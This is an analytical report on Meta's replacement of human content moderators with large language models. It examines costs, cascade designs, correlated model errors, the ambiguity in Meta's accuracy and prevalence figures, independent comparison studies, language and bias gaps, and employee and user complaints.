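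A better model would also reduce human work by giving more posts scores near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. Outsiders who don't know the thresholds can't tell how much of Meta's reduction in human review came from better models and how much from accepting less certain decisions.

### Cheap models first

Running a large model on every post would be expensive. Yang and colleagues put the cost of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at $3,444 per million videos. People make hundreds of billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and at that price every 100 billion posts would cost $344 million to review. Text and photos should cost less than video, but the total would still be large.

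Platforms therefore use a cascade, in which a lightweight model screens every post and a larger one examines only those that look suspicious. TikTok's first stage compares each new video with a bank of known violations and passes similar ones to the large model. Wang and colleagues report that this removed 97.5% of videos from the queue and cut computing to 1.5% of what the large model would have needed to review every video.

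A violation that the first stage misses never reaches the large model. If each stage catches 90% of the violations it receives, the two together catch only 81%. A first stage that looks for similarity to old violations is also likely to miss new kinds. Engineers can set it to pass on anything remotely suspicious, but then the second stage has more to review. OpenAI does this for self-harm and biology, where small classifiers flag anything on those topics and a reasoning model then judges it. For some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

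ByteDance has since cut the cost of its captioning model to about $180 per million videos, low enough to run it on every upload. A first filter uses the captions, and a smaller model then selects which videos to remove. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, the new system reduced the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146% and also reduced wrongful enforcement.

The classmate's photo might never reach a cascade unless a user reports it. Meta now generally waits for users to report lesser violations, so the person who reports a post often does the first screening.

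### Changing a rule

To make a classifier apply Meta's new rule on QAnon and Antifa content, people would have to label a large set of posts under the rule, and engineers would have to retrain the model on them. With an LLM, a policy writer can instead edit a paragraph of the policy. OpenAI says it can update its internal moderation model's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. ByteDance replaced more than 1,000 models, each built for one policy, with a single system, so it has far fewer models to maintain.

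An edit works only if the model follows the new text, and many models have absorbed a general idea of hate speech that they may apply instead. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on deliberately contradictory policies. One hate-speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, and another only violent threats against a few. The same post broke some policies and was fine under others, so the model had to read the policy it was given to answer correctly. CoPE has 9 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading models, but it equalled or beat OpenAI's older GPT-4o on most types of content. It was weakest on harassment, with an F1 score of 73%, compared with 91% on hate speech. The method needs clear rules, and the researchers left out policies that depend on a poster's intentions, which often matter in bullying.

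A model trained too closely on one set of rules can be worse at applying another. Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms, mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. Majumdar and colleagues found that, given Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.24 on a random sample of posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from. Meta has not said whether it uses Llama Guard to moderate Facebook or Instagram.

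Labelled data is still useful, even though models can now follow written instructions. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. At TikTok, an LLM initially had an F1 of 31%, compared with 37% for the company's existing type of classifier. After training on moderation examples, the LLM reached 61%, using 2% as many human labels as the classifier had needed.

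Small changes in wording can also alter a model's decisions in unintended ways. Turk (2026) argues in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written prompt can never fully control what a model does. A platform that changes one paragraph of its prompt therefore needs to test the model again, including on posts that the change should not affect.

A classifier usually needs labelled examples from each language it handles, while an LLM can apply an English rule to a Polish caption. This makes Meta's announced wide language coverage plausible, but quality can still vary by language. On general exam questions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. Those questions don't measure moderation, but a model that understands less Yoruba will probably also miss more Yoruba slang. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta employees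 saw particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English.

### Learning from reviewers' decisions

Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions, heise reported. A model can learn from such decisions how a platform applies its rules in cases their wording doesn't settle. OpenAI similarly rewarded its internal model during training when its judgments matched those of human experts.

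The model also learns some of the reviewers' mistakes. A tired reviewer's occasional wrong click does little damage, because most of the thousands of other examples contradict it. Mistakes that many reviewers share are more serious. If most reviewers misread a joke from one region as a threat, the joke will be labeled a violation in the training data, and the model will learn to remove it. If Meta then tests the model against decisions by the same reviewers, those removals will be counted as correct.

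Meta compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers, which should catch some of these errors if the reviewers don't share them. Appeals could also help, since someone has looked at the post a second time. But appeals cover only decisions that users chose to contest, which leaves out people who don't understand the process or have given up on it.

Past decisions also reflect the rules in force at the time. Meta relaxed its hate-speech rules in January 2025, so a model trained on correct removals from 2024 may remove posts that are now allowed. Engineers can discard the outdated decisions or have people relabel those posts.

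Some developers use another model to produce the labels. In CoPE's case, a GPT-4-based tool labelled each post twice, using two differently worded versions of the same policy. People then reviewed mainly the posts where the two labels differed. This saved a lot of work, but if the tool gave a post the same wrong label both times, nobody was likely to notice.

### When one model replaces many reviewers

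A language model tends to repeat the same mistake, whereas thousands of reviewers make different ones. Suppose 1,000 people post a new slang phrase that sounds like a threat but isn't one. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of misreading it, they will remove about 100 of the posts, and most appeals will succeed because the next reviewer will probably understand the phrase. An LLM that misreads it may remove nearly all 1,000 posts and, if it also handles the appeals, will probably reject them. The model could still make fewer mistakes overall than the reviewers, but its mistakes would be concentrated among people who use that phrase.

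The theory of "algorithmic monoculture" deals with this problem. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than if independent, less consistent judges had made the decisions. Meta's reviewers were never fully independent, since they followed one rulebook and, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues, frontline reviewers usually have little discretion. But they still brought different languages and backgrounds to the job.

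Adding a second model from another company may not protect much against the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

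Some of this overlap may occur because the questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that estimates of excess agreement between models depend heavily on how researchers account for difficulty. Whatever the cause, a user whose harmless post was removed is likely to see a second model repeat the first one's mistake.

Models can also disagree for arbitrary reasons. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained small language models to detect toxic posts, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The decision on about 30% of posts depended on the seed. Those models are old and much weaker than current LLMs, but a platform still has to choose one version, and that version's arbitrary decisions apply to everyone.

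A single system is easier to repair because one correction can fix a mistake everywhere at once, but a fault spreads just as fast. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period".

Shared errors are also hard to detect if another model does the checking. When Kim and colleagues used one LLM to grade others, the grader marked mistakes it shared with them as correct, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Meta is also using AI to help measure prevalence, so it will need people to label some of the samples independently.

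## Do Meta's figures show that the new systems perform better?

The new systems probably perform better on average, but Meta has not published enough to show how much better, or for which kinds of content they do not. Its evidence consists of test results, released in March and November 2026, and regular enforcement statistics, which combine decisions by people, older software and LLMs.

### The March test results

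One of the new systems looks for scammers who try to trick people into giving away their login details. Meta said it stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught before. The comparison is only with review teams, so Meta's older software or user reports might have stopped some of these attempts anyway. Meta also did not estimate the total number of attempts, so 5,000 could be most of them or a tiny share. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, about 435,000 a day, but an advertisement is not the same as a phishing attempt. The new system might also miss attempts that a review team would have caught, so the extra catches don't show that it could replace the team.

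Another system detects accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta's newsroom post said the system had helped to cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Its companion page said AI had cut reports of "high-profile impersonation" by 80%. The second claim seems to cover a wider group and gives AI more of the credit. If Meta picked the celebrities who had the most reports at the start, some of the drop would have happened anyway as waves of fake accounts passed. Meta did not say how many fan pages, parodies or namesakes the system removed by mistake. Still, an 80% drop is hard to explain unless people were seeing fewer fakes.

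The result for adult sexual solicitation (posts in which adults offer or ask for sex) is more informative because it covers both missed violations and wrongful removals. The AI found over twice as much violating content as people did, and its mistake rate was more than 60% lower. For example, if reviewers remove 120 posts, 20 of them wrongly, one removal in six is a mistake. An AI that finds 200 violations instead of 100, with a mistake rate 60% lower, makes about 14 wrongful removals. That is only 29% fewer than the reviewers made, but the AI is clearly better on both counts.

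If the reviewers and the AI judged the same posts, the reviewers must have missed more than half of the violations. That is possible, since people who sell sex online often use coded wording, and a moderator may have less than a minute to notice it. But the AI may have scanned many posts that never reached a reviewer. In that case, much of the gain came from looking at more posts, and the result is weaker evidence about whose judgment is better.

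The system that detected a fake sporting-goods shop also reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7% when Meta tested it more broadly. Views are a useful measure because an advertisement that nobody sees does no harm. But Meta can only count views of bad advertisements that it eventually identifies, and it did not say how many honest advertisers the system blocked. It also did not say whether it compared two groups of users at the same time or the same users before and after. The 7% reduction is the smallest of the March results and came from a wider test, so it may be a better guide than the others to performance outside a trial.

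Meta's claim to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online is hard to compare with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages, because the new figure is a share of people rather than a number of languages. Eighty widely spoken languages might already have reached most people online. The remaining 2% amounts to 20 million people in every billion. Meta's argument that the AI can add capacity in any language as needed is stronger. In early 2025 Meta had one Maltese reviewer for the whole EU, and AI could add capacity in Maltese without Meta having to recruit another.

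### The November claim

In November, Meta gave the Guardian a more general result, which Harrison Dupré quotes. Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations, but it did not say what it counted as a mistake.

On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 items, 100,000 break a rule. Human reviewers find 80,000 of these and wrongly remove 10,000 harmless items. The model finds 10% more violations, or 88,000, and misses 12,000. How many harmless items it wrongly removes depends on what the 13% refers to.

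| What falls by 13% | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | All errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Human reviewers, for comparison) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 88.9% |
| Number of wrongful removals | 8,700 | 12,000 | 20,700 | 91.0% |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all removals | 9,400 | 12,000 | 21,400 | 90.3% |
| All errors, including missed violations | 14,100 | 12,000 | 26,100 | 86.2% |

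In the last row, the model makes 13% fewer errors overall than people did but removes 41% more harmless posts. A platform could get much the same result by lowering its threshold and removing more of everything. The results in the two rows above would be real progress, because changing the threshold alone normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

One of the two better readings is more likely, because when Meta wrote about "enforcement mistakes" in 2025, it meant removed content that broke no rule, and in November it mentioned the extra violations separately. Meta could settle the question by publishing the four numbers behind the two percentages: how many violations people and the model each found, and how many harmless posts each removed.

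A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes on average can still make more mistakes on some kinds of content. Suppose the reviewers make 10,000 wrongful removals, of which 9,000 involve spam and nudity and 1,000 involve threats and bullying. If the model makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, it makes 7,200 plus 1,500, or 8,700 in total, which is 13% fewer than the reviewers.

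Meta also did not say whether the humans were its experts or ordinary moderators, or how large the test was. The difference could easily be luck if people made 100 mistakes and the model made 87, but not if they made 10,000 and 8,700. Given its resources, Meta probably ran the larger kind of test.

The average gains are far smaller than the gain Meta reported in March for sexual solicitation, where the AI found twice as much. Meta presumably chose some of its best results for the March announcement. The November figures, which show a modest improvement, are the better guide to what the change might achieve across all types of content.

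### Precision since the rollout began

Meta's enforcement statistics cover what happened on Facebook and Instagram, whereas tests show what a system can do under chosen conditions. The latest statistics, in the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), run to the end of June 2026. By then, LLMs had taken over about half of human review requests, according to the Financial Times' sources.

| Measure | Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Meta's explanation |
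|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | more than 90% (Q3) | about 91% | none |
| Precision, Instagram | more than 87% (Q3) | about 92% | none |
| Views of adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4) | 0.07–0.08% | LLMs closed gaps in enforcement |
| Views of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4) | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |
| Views of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4) | 0.14–0.15% | real-world events |

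Precision on Facebook may not have changed, because "more than 90%" could mean 91%. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8%, which is a substantial improvement if the measurement is sound.

Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of the content it removed (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. The estimate covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. It is also limited to individual pieces of content, so it would not include the mistaken account deletions that Constantin described in July (*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, 2026).

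Replacing reviewers with LLMs could hardly have raised precision on Instagram by several points on its own. Suppose people used to make 20% of all removals, which is close to the share on Facebook in the EU, and half of those removals then passed to LLMs. If people were wrong in 10% of their removals and LLMs in 8.7%, overall precision would rise by a tenth of 1.3 percentage points, or 0.13 points, which is too little to show in figures rounded to a whole percent. Something else must also have changed. LLMs may have replaced older classifiers as well as people, or Meta may have adjusted the classifiers themselves.

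The mix of content also affects the average. Meta removes hundreds of millions of spam items from Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). For that reason, Meta calculates wrongful removals separately for each type of violation before adding them up. For example, if a platform removes 100 million spam posts with 95% precision and 10 million other posts with 70% precision, its overall precision is 92.7%. If spammers become less active and it removes only 50 million spam posts, its overall precision drops to 90.8%, even though it judges each type of post as well as before.

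A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, which makes comparisons even harder. Meta did not say how long the bug lasted or which system it affected. If it lasted a week, it added about 8% to wrongful removals that quarter. A comparison with a later quarter would then show an improvement simply because Meta had fixed the bug.

Meta's decision in January 2025 to demand more certainty before removing posts is a larger obstacle to judging the new systems. Meta had cut its mistakes in the United States by more than 75% by that summer, before it began deploying those systems. Changes to thresholds and older software can therefore have a much bigger effect than the 13% Meta reported for LLMs. Such changes continued after the decision took effect. Meta attributed a fall in views of violent content on Facebook at the end of 2025 to adjustments in its detection technology. Social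 Media Today noted that Meta's own detection of bullying had dropped by 20% over three quarters.

Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* has three overall measures: the volume of removals, precision and the number of false positives. None of them counts missed violations, so they do not show whether Meta is now missing more, as figures for recall would. Meta also does not give separate precision figures for each language, or for people and LLMs.

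Some of Meta's other percentages look like recall but measure how often Meta found content before anyone reported it. Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97% of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). It also took down 92% of the scam advertisements it removed in 2025 before anyone reported them. Neither percentage counts items that nobody found, so a platform could report 97% proactive detection and still miss most of the violating content.

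### Using AI to measure what is left

Meta credits LLMs with only one change in these worldwide statistics, a large fall in views of nudity on Facebook, from roughly 1,050 views per million to 750. It attributes the rise in violent content, by about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram, to real-world events that it does not name. Both explanations are plausible. But in March Meta had listed repetitive reviews of graphic material among the first tasks for the new systems, so a rise in graphic content during the rollout deserves a closer check. A comparison between places where LLMs had and had not taken over would help, but Meta has not published one.

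Changes in labelling have moved Meta's estimates of prevalence more than once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in its estimate of violent content on Facebook to training that helped staff label violations more accurately. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, with no known change in what users saw. Meta again cited training, along with new review procedures. The fall on Facebook that Meta credits to LLMs is smaller, at a little under a third.

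The report with the lower nudity figure was also the first due to reflect Meta's use of AI to measure prevalence, while the figure for late 2025 came from the old method. The comparison may therefore combine a change in how Meta removes nudity with a change in how it counts the nudity that remains. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* (2022) acknowledges that changes in method or policy alter the metrics. Meta did not explain in its overview of the 2026 figures how much of the labelling AI had done or what the old method would have found.

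Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1,000 of every million views go to violating posts, and that a model can detect the posts behind 800 of those views but not the other 200. If Meta uses that model both to remove posts and to label the sample afterwards, the model will find no violations, and estimated prevalence will be zero when the true figure is 0.02%. Labelling with a different model would give a better estimate, and having people check part of the sample would give a better one still. Meta may also have understated the fall in nudity, if AI detects violations that tired labellers used to overlook.

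Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has published a method that deals with part of this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how the company draws a random sample of views every day and has an LLM label the content under written policies. The sample includes more content that looks risky or that many people saw. Pinterest corrects for this by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. It checks the LLM against a gold set of items whose correct labels are already settled.

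Pinterest also keeps the models that remove content separate from the labelling. It uses their scores to help choose which items to sample, but not to label them, and an item they rate as harmless can still be sampled. This keeps the estimates comparable when Pinterest changes its removal thresholds, and readers of Meta's figures need the same comparability. Meta may well use similar safeguards, but it hasn't described them. Pinterest does publish less than Meta about sensitive policies, keeping its actual prevalence levels confidential.

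Even a perfect estimate of prevalence would count only content that Meta's rules forbid, and Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in 2025. Meta found that prevalence was steady in most areas. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The rule change may partly explain the difference.

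### The test before deployment

The most important test for the vendors' staff is the one a system must pass before it takes over their work. When Meta compares a system with its most experienced reviewers, it probably treats those reviewers' decisions as correct. If ordinary moderators disagreed with them on 100 of 1,000 posts and the AI disagreed on 87, Meta could say that the AI had made 13% fewer mistakes.

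Scoring the systems against experts' decisions is sensible, since someone has to decide what the right answers are. But a system is then marked wrong whenever it detects something the experts missed. Having outside specialists label some of the posts, without seeing the experts' or the system's decisions, would show how often this happens.

If the new systems only have to outperform existing moderation, the standard is lowest where that moderation is worst. In Maltese, Meta reversed about a quarter of its automated decisions on ordinary Facebook posts, so a new system that got one in five wrong would count as progress despite its high error rate. Meta's accuracy benchmarks may rule out such a system, but Meta has not disclosed them.

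Meta also did not break its figures down by language. If a language accounts for 1% of all mistakes, the AI could make twice as many in that language and raise the total by only 1%. Meta requires a system to perform better "in all of our tests", which would prevent this if Meta tested each language separately, but it has not listed its tests. It already publishes reversal rates for 24 languages in the EU, so it can evidently produce figures by language.

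Meta could settle much of the uncertainty with a fairly simple experiment. For a month, it could randomly assign half of the reported posts in each language to an LLM and half to people. Experts who did not know whether an LLM or a person had reviewed each post could then check a sample from both halves, including posts that stayed up. Because the rules, news events and thresholds for sending posts to review would be the same for both halves, any clear difference would come from the reviewers. Meta may have done something like this internally.

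Meta has let outsiders examine its enforcement metrics before. In 2019 the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of academics from several countries, found the metrics reasonable and in line with best practice, and recommended more openness. The group assessed whether Meta was measuring violations sensibly, years before the company had LLMs to compare with human reviewers.

### The Oversight Board's response

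The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, welcomed the prospect in the March announcement of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. They also hoped that users would get better explanations of decisions, that AI would find violations on a scale people could not manage, and that reviewers would see less of the worst material. All of these benefits depended on the systems meeting Meta's goals.

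Meta wrote that its new models could adapt to cultural nuance, slang, code words and the changing meanings of emoji. The co-chairs replied that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and warned about bias, invented information and crises that develop faster than a company can correct its models. Meta may be right about its newest models, since the Board was drawing on experience with earlier systems, but neither side published test results on these points.

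They were also uneasy about LLMs deciding which speech stays online "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". They wanted companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards, and to audit the models' actual performance regularly so that people could help retrain them. Regular audits go further than a test before launch, because a model that did well on last year's posts may do badly when a war or an election changes what people write.

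The co-chairs asked for published test results that cover different cultures and conflict zones. Eight months later, Meta's statement to the Guardian gave two averages and no breakdown. Averages cannot meet the request. A mistake during a war can silence a witness or leave up a call for violence, but posts from any one conflict make up such a tiny part of a worldwide test that errors on them barely change the average.

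The Oversight Board has begun to study the use of LLMs in content moderation. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, the Board will use this research to advise the whole technology industry on how to moderate with LLMs while protecting free expression and reducing harm.

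## What do independent studies, staff and users report?

Independent studies have found that LLMs cost far less than human reviewers and often find more violations, but they also tend to flag more harmless posts. The researchers tested publicly available models, not Meta's system. Meta's employees and users have reported many wrongful removals and bans since 2025, but few of these can be traced to the new systems.

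### Models and reviewers on the same posts

The most direct comparison is *AI vs. Human Moderators*, a 2025 study by employees of Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid content they don't want to appear beside. Professional reviewers and six AI models judged 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, using at most the first minute of each. The videos were split evenly among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content.

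| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 98% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 91% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 91% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 87% | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found about as many of the 823 risky videos as human reviewers did. Judging by precision, however, it wrongly flagged roughly 150 videos, while the reviewers wrongly flagged about 16. The cheaper Flash-Lite cost about 2 cents a video, compared with 65 cents for the reviewers.

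The study's design favours the human reviewers. A senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their decisions, and someone who can see an existing decision may accept it in a borderline case. The models tested had no training for the task, whereas Meta trains its LLMs on past decisions. The tested models are also several generations old, so the seven-point gap in F1 is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

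Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, against Bluesky's live moderation. Bluesky uses software to label material such as nudity and gore, and people to label rude, intolerant and threatening posts. The researchers judged that 27 of 1,000 random posts broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. GPT-5.6 found about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts in the study cost between $26 and $49, or about a cent per post.

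The sample had only 27 violations, so one post changes recall by almost four percentage points, and the ranking of the two models is uncertain. The gap between the models and Bluesky is too large to be chance. But Bluesky's moderators may never have seen most of the posts they missed, in which case the low recall reflects a shortage of staff rather than poor judgment. The researchers also had to decide for themselves which posts were violations, because Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules.

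Hate speech is harder for AI to identify. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained annotators, all native speakers of the tweet's language, labelled each one. GPT-5.1, given no examples, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many that weren't hateful.

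Hate speech is hard to detect accurately partly because it is rare. On average, 0.29% of the tweets in each language were hateful. If half the posts in a test set were hateful, a model that catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would be correct in 99% of its flags. Among 10,000 ordinary tweets, 29 of them hateful, the same model would catch 26 and wrongly flag about 100, so only 21% of its flags would be correct. More than half of Zefr's videos were risky, so this problem barely affected the models tested on them.

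An LLM that replaces a Meta reviewer has an easier task than one that scans every post, because users or software have already flagged the posts in the queue and a larger share of them break a rule. The Twitter result is more relevant to LLMs that search for violations on their own, as some of Meta's new systems do.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using software to rank posts for human moderators, who then make the decisions. Older classifiers were unreliable at deciding which tweets were hateful, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they scored highest. In a simulation, moderators who started with the highest-scored tweets could prevent 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, they prevented only about a quarter of such engagement across six languages. The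 researchers conclude that moderation without human review leaves up more hate and removes more legitimate speech.

Newer models trained on Meta's own decisions would likely do better than GPT-5.1 did without such training. But any model's score is limited, because even the annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful.

Moderators often disagree in practice as well. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million actions by volunteer moderators and bots in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. In about one case in seven, two of them made opposite decisions on the same item. The researchers then gave language models 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, and compared the models' answers with the final decision. The models did worse on the disputed half and matched moderators more consistently on removals than on approvals.

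Replacing people carries the most risk in these cases, but it is also hardest here to say that a model was wrong. On Reddit, the last moderator's decision counts as correct. A case may also be undisputed because nobody reviewed it a second time.

### Other languages, coded speech and slurs

Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and the older classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages. These models also did worse in English than in several other European languages, so plenty of training text does not guarantee good results. Zefr's models were generally weaker outside English too, and all six classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

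The moderation that LLMs are replacing was often poor in these languages as well. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that Facebook had only two people to review Sinhala when anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018. In 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 submitted advertisements, in English and four Indian languages, that contained hateful language about Muslims. An LLM that is weaker in Kannada than in English could still moderate Kannada better than the earlier system did. It could also wrongly remove far more Kannada posts, because it can review all of them and a small team of reviewers cannot.

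Classifiers make mistakes about context in every language. In the Twitter study, many of the harmless tweets that classifiers rated most hateful were crude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Others quoted hate speech, as when a woman posts an insult she received in order to condemn it. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, present a similar problem because the words are the same as in an attack and only the speaker and audience differ.

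Sarcasm also depends on what the speaker meant. Alipour and colleagues found that disputed cases included a disproportionate share of trolling, where moderators often cannot tell a user's intent from the words. According to The Decoder, Meta says its LLMs handle satire and changing language better than classifiers do. That is plausible, but outperforming classifiers is a lower standard than outperforming a person who understands the joke.

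Turk argues that an LLM judges posts through "a warped mirror of past language" rather than by how people use words now. A group may invent a code word or reclaim an old insult after the model's training has ended. A platform can add the new meaning to the model's instructions within hours, which partly answers the objection, but someone has to notice the change first. Moderators who speak the language are well placed to do so.

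Some errors depend on whom a post attacks. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), models judged hateful sentences that differed only in the target group. Two models missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them treated misogynistic slurs as expressions of personal dislike. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) cites a similar gap of 10% in an older test, where almost all the models were less accurate on toxic posts about Jews.

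### Whether models agree with each other

Published studies seem to conflict on whether LLMs agree with one another about the same content. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research showing that they often disagree markedly, but Majumdar and colleagues found that the models they tested usually chose the same label. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, scored 0.78 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect. They agreed more on the other samples.

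The difference depends partly on the posts. Most posts are harmless and models easily agree on them, but they disagree more about borderline ones. For example, Gemma often labelled a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labelled it safe, citing the exceptions, a disagreement two human moderators might also have.

The choice of model also affects how accurate AI review is and which errors it makes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports F1 scores from 44% to 82% for five small open models. The weakest, Llama 3.1, tended to flag everything, which would lead a platform to remove too much, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of harmful content.

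Meta's move from Gemini to Muse Spark could therefore change many individual decisions even if the two models are equally accurate. If each model gets 9% of posts wrong, and they make their mistakes on different posts, their decisions would differ on 18% of posts. Some users would find that Meta removes posts it used to allow.

### What Meta's employees report

Criticism from inside Meta became public in June 2026, including complaints that the rollout was too fast and poorly measured. One insider told the Financial Times that LLMs still removed or shadow-banned harmless content (hid it from other users without telling the person who posted it), according to The Decoder. heise also reports that the models hid harmless content.

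If this happens often, Meta's published figures will understate the problem, because people rarely appeal decisions they don't know about and Meta estimates precision from samples of removed content, which exclude content it has hidden. Meta answered the critics with its own test results, in which LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people.

The Guardian's report of 25 November, by Aisha Down, draws on several unnamed employees. It describes "skeleton teams", "some cut by at times half or two-thirds of their staff" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Later summaries disagree about whether some teams lost that share of their staff or kept it, but the quoted wording shows that they lost it.

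The employees said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and frequently removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said it had become harder to get mistakes fixed. One told the newspaper that it was "so much more difficult now" and that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help, particularly with a complicated case, Harrison Dupré reports.

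Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to one employee, Meta was losing both lower-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya, and full-time staff who handled complex cases. If so, the cuts included the people meant to handle what the AI could not. The Guardian described a mixture of LLMs and older algorithms that even Meta's employees found hard to understand.

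One employee said AI gave Meta "plausible deniability", the phrase Sarah Roberts used about the company's vendors in 2020. As an example, the employees cited changes in late 2023 that sharply limited the reach of posts by Palestinians. Those changes came more than two years before the March 2026 announcement, so they support a complaint about automation in general rather than about the new LLMs.

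Meta told the Guardian that everyone was subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation were "baseless". It repeated its test results and said that users could appeal. On Palestinian content, it said it had commissioned an independent human rights review and now sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect.

Meta's averages and its employees' accounts could both be accurate. Employees who handle escalated complaints mostly see wrong decisions, so they cannot judge well how common mistakes are, but they know much better whether a team still exists and whether anyone answers when they ask for help. Meta's reply, as Bot Mutiny and Harrison Dupré report it, does not address either point.

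### Counts of account takedowns

The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which documented 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about six times the 2025 total.

The number of recorded incidents had been rising before Meta announced its plan. Repro Uncensored recorded 81 in 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Repro Uncensored's 2025 count covered removals and severe restrictions affecting groups that work on gender, health and justice. In a wave that began in October 2025, Meta removed or restricted the accounts of more than 50 organisations, including abortion providers and queer groups. Meta denied that censorship was increasing.

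Complaint counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many wrongful takedowns went unreported or how many of the reported takedowns were correct. Complaints can also rise while mistakes fall. If a platform wrongly bans 10,000 accounts in a year and 2% of the owners contact a monitoring group, the group records 200 cases. If wrongful bans fall to 8,000 the next year, but publicity raises the share of owners who contact the group to 8%, it records 640.

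Some of the takedowns may not have been moderation mistakes. Repro Uncensored said Instagram had restricted or suspended accounts supporting President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during Brazil's election runoff. Meta said most of the Brazilian takedowns complied with valid court orders or electoral rules. Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report does not specify how many of the 657 incidents involved AI.

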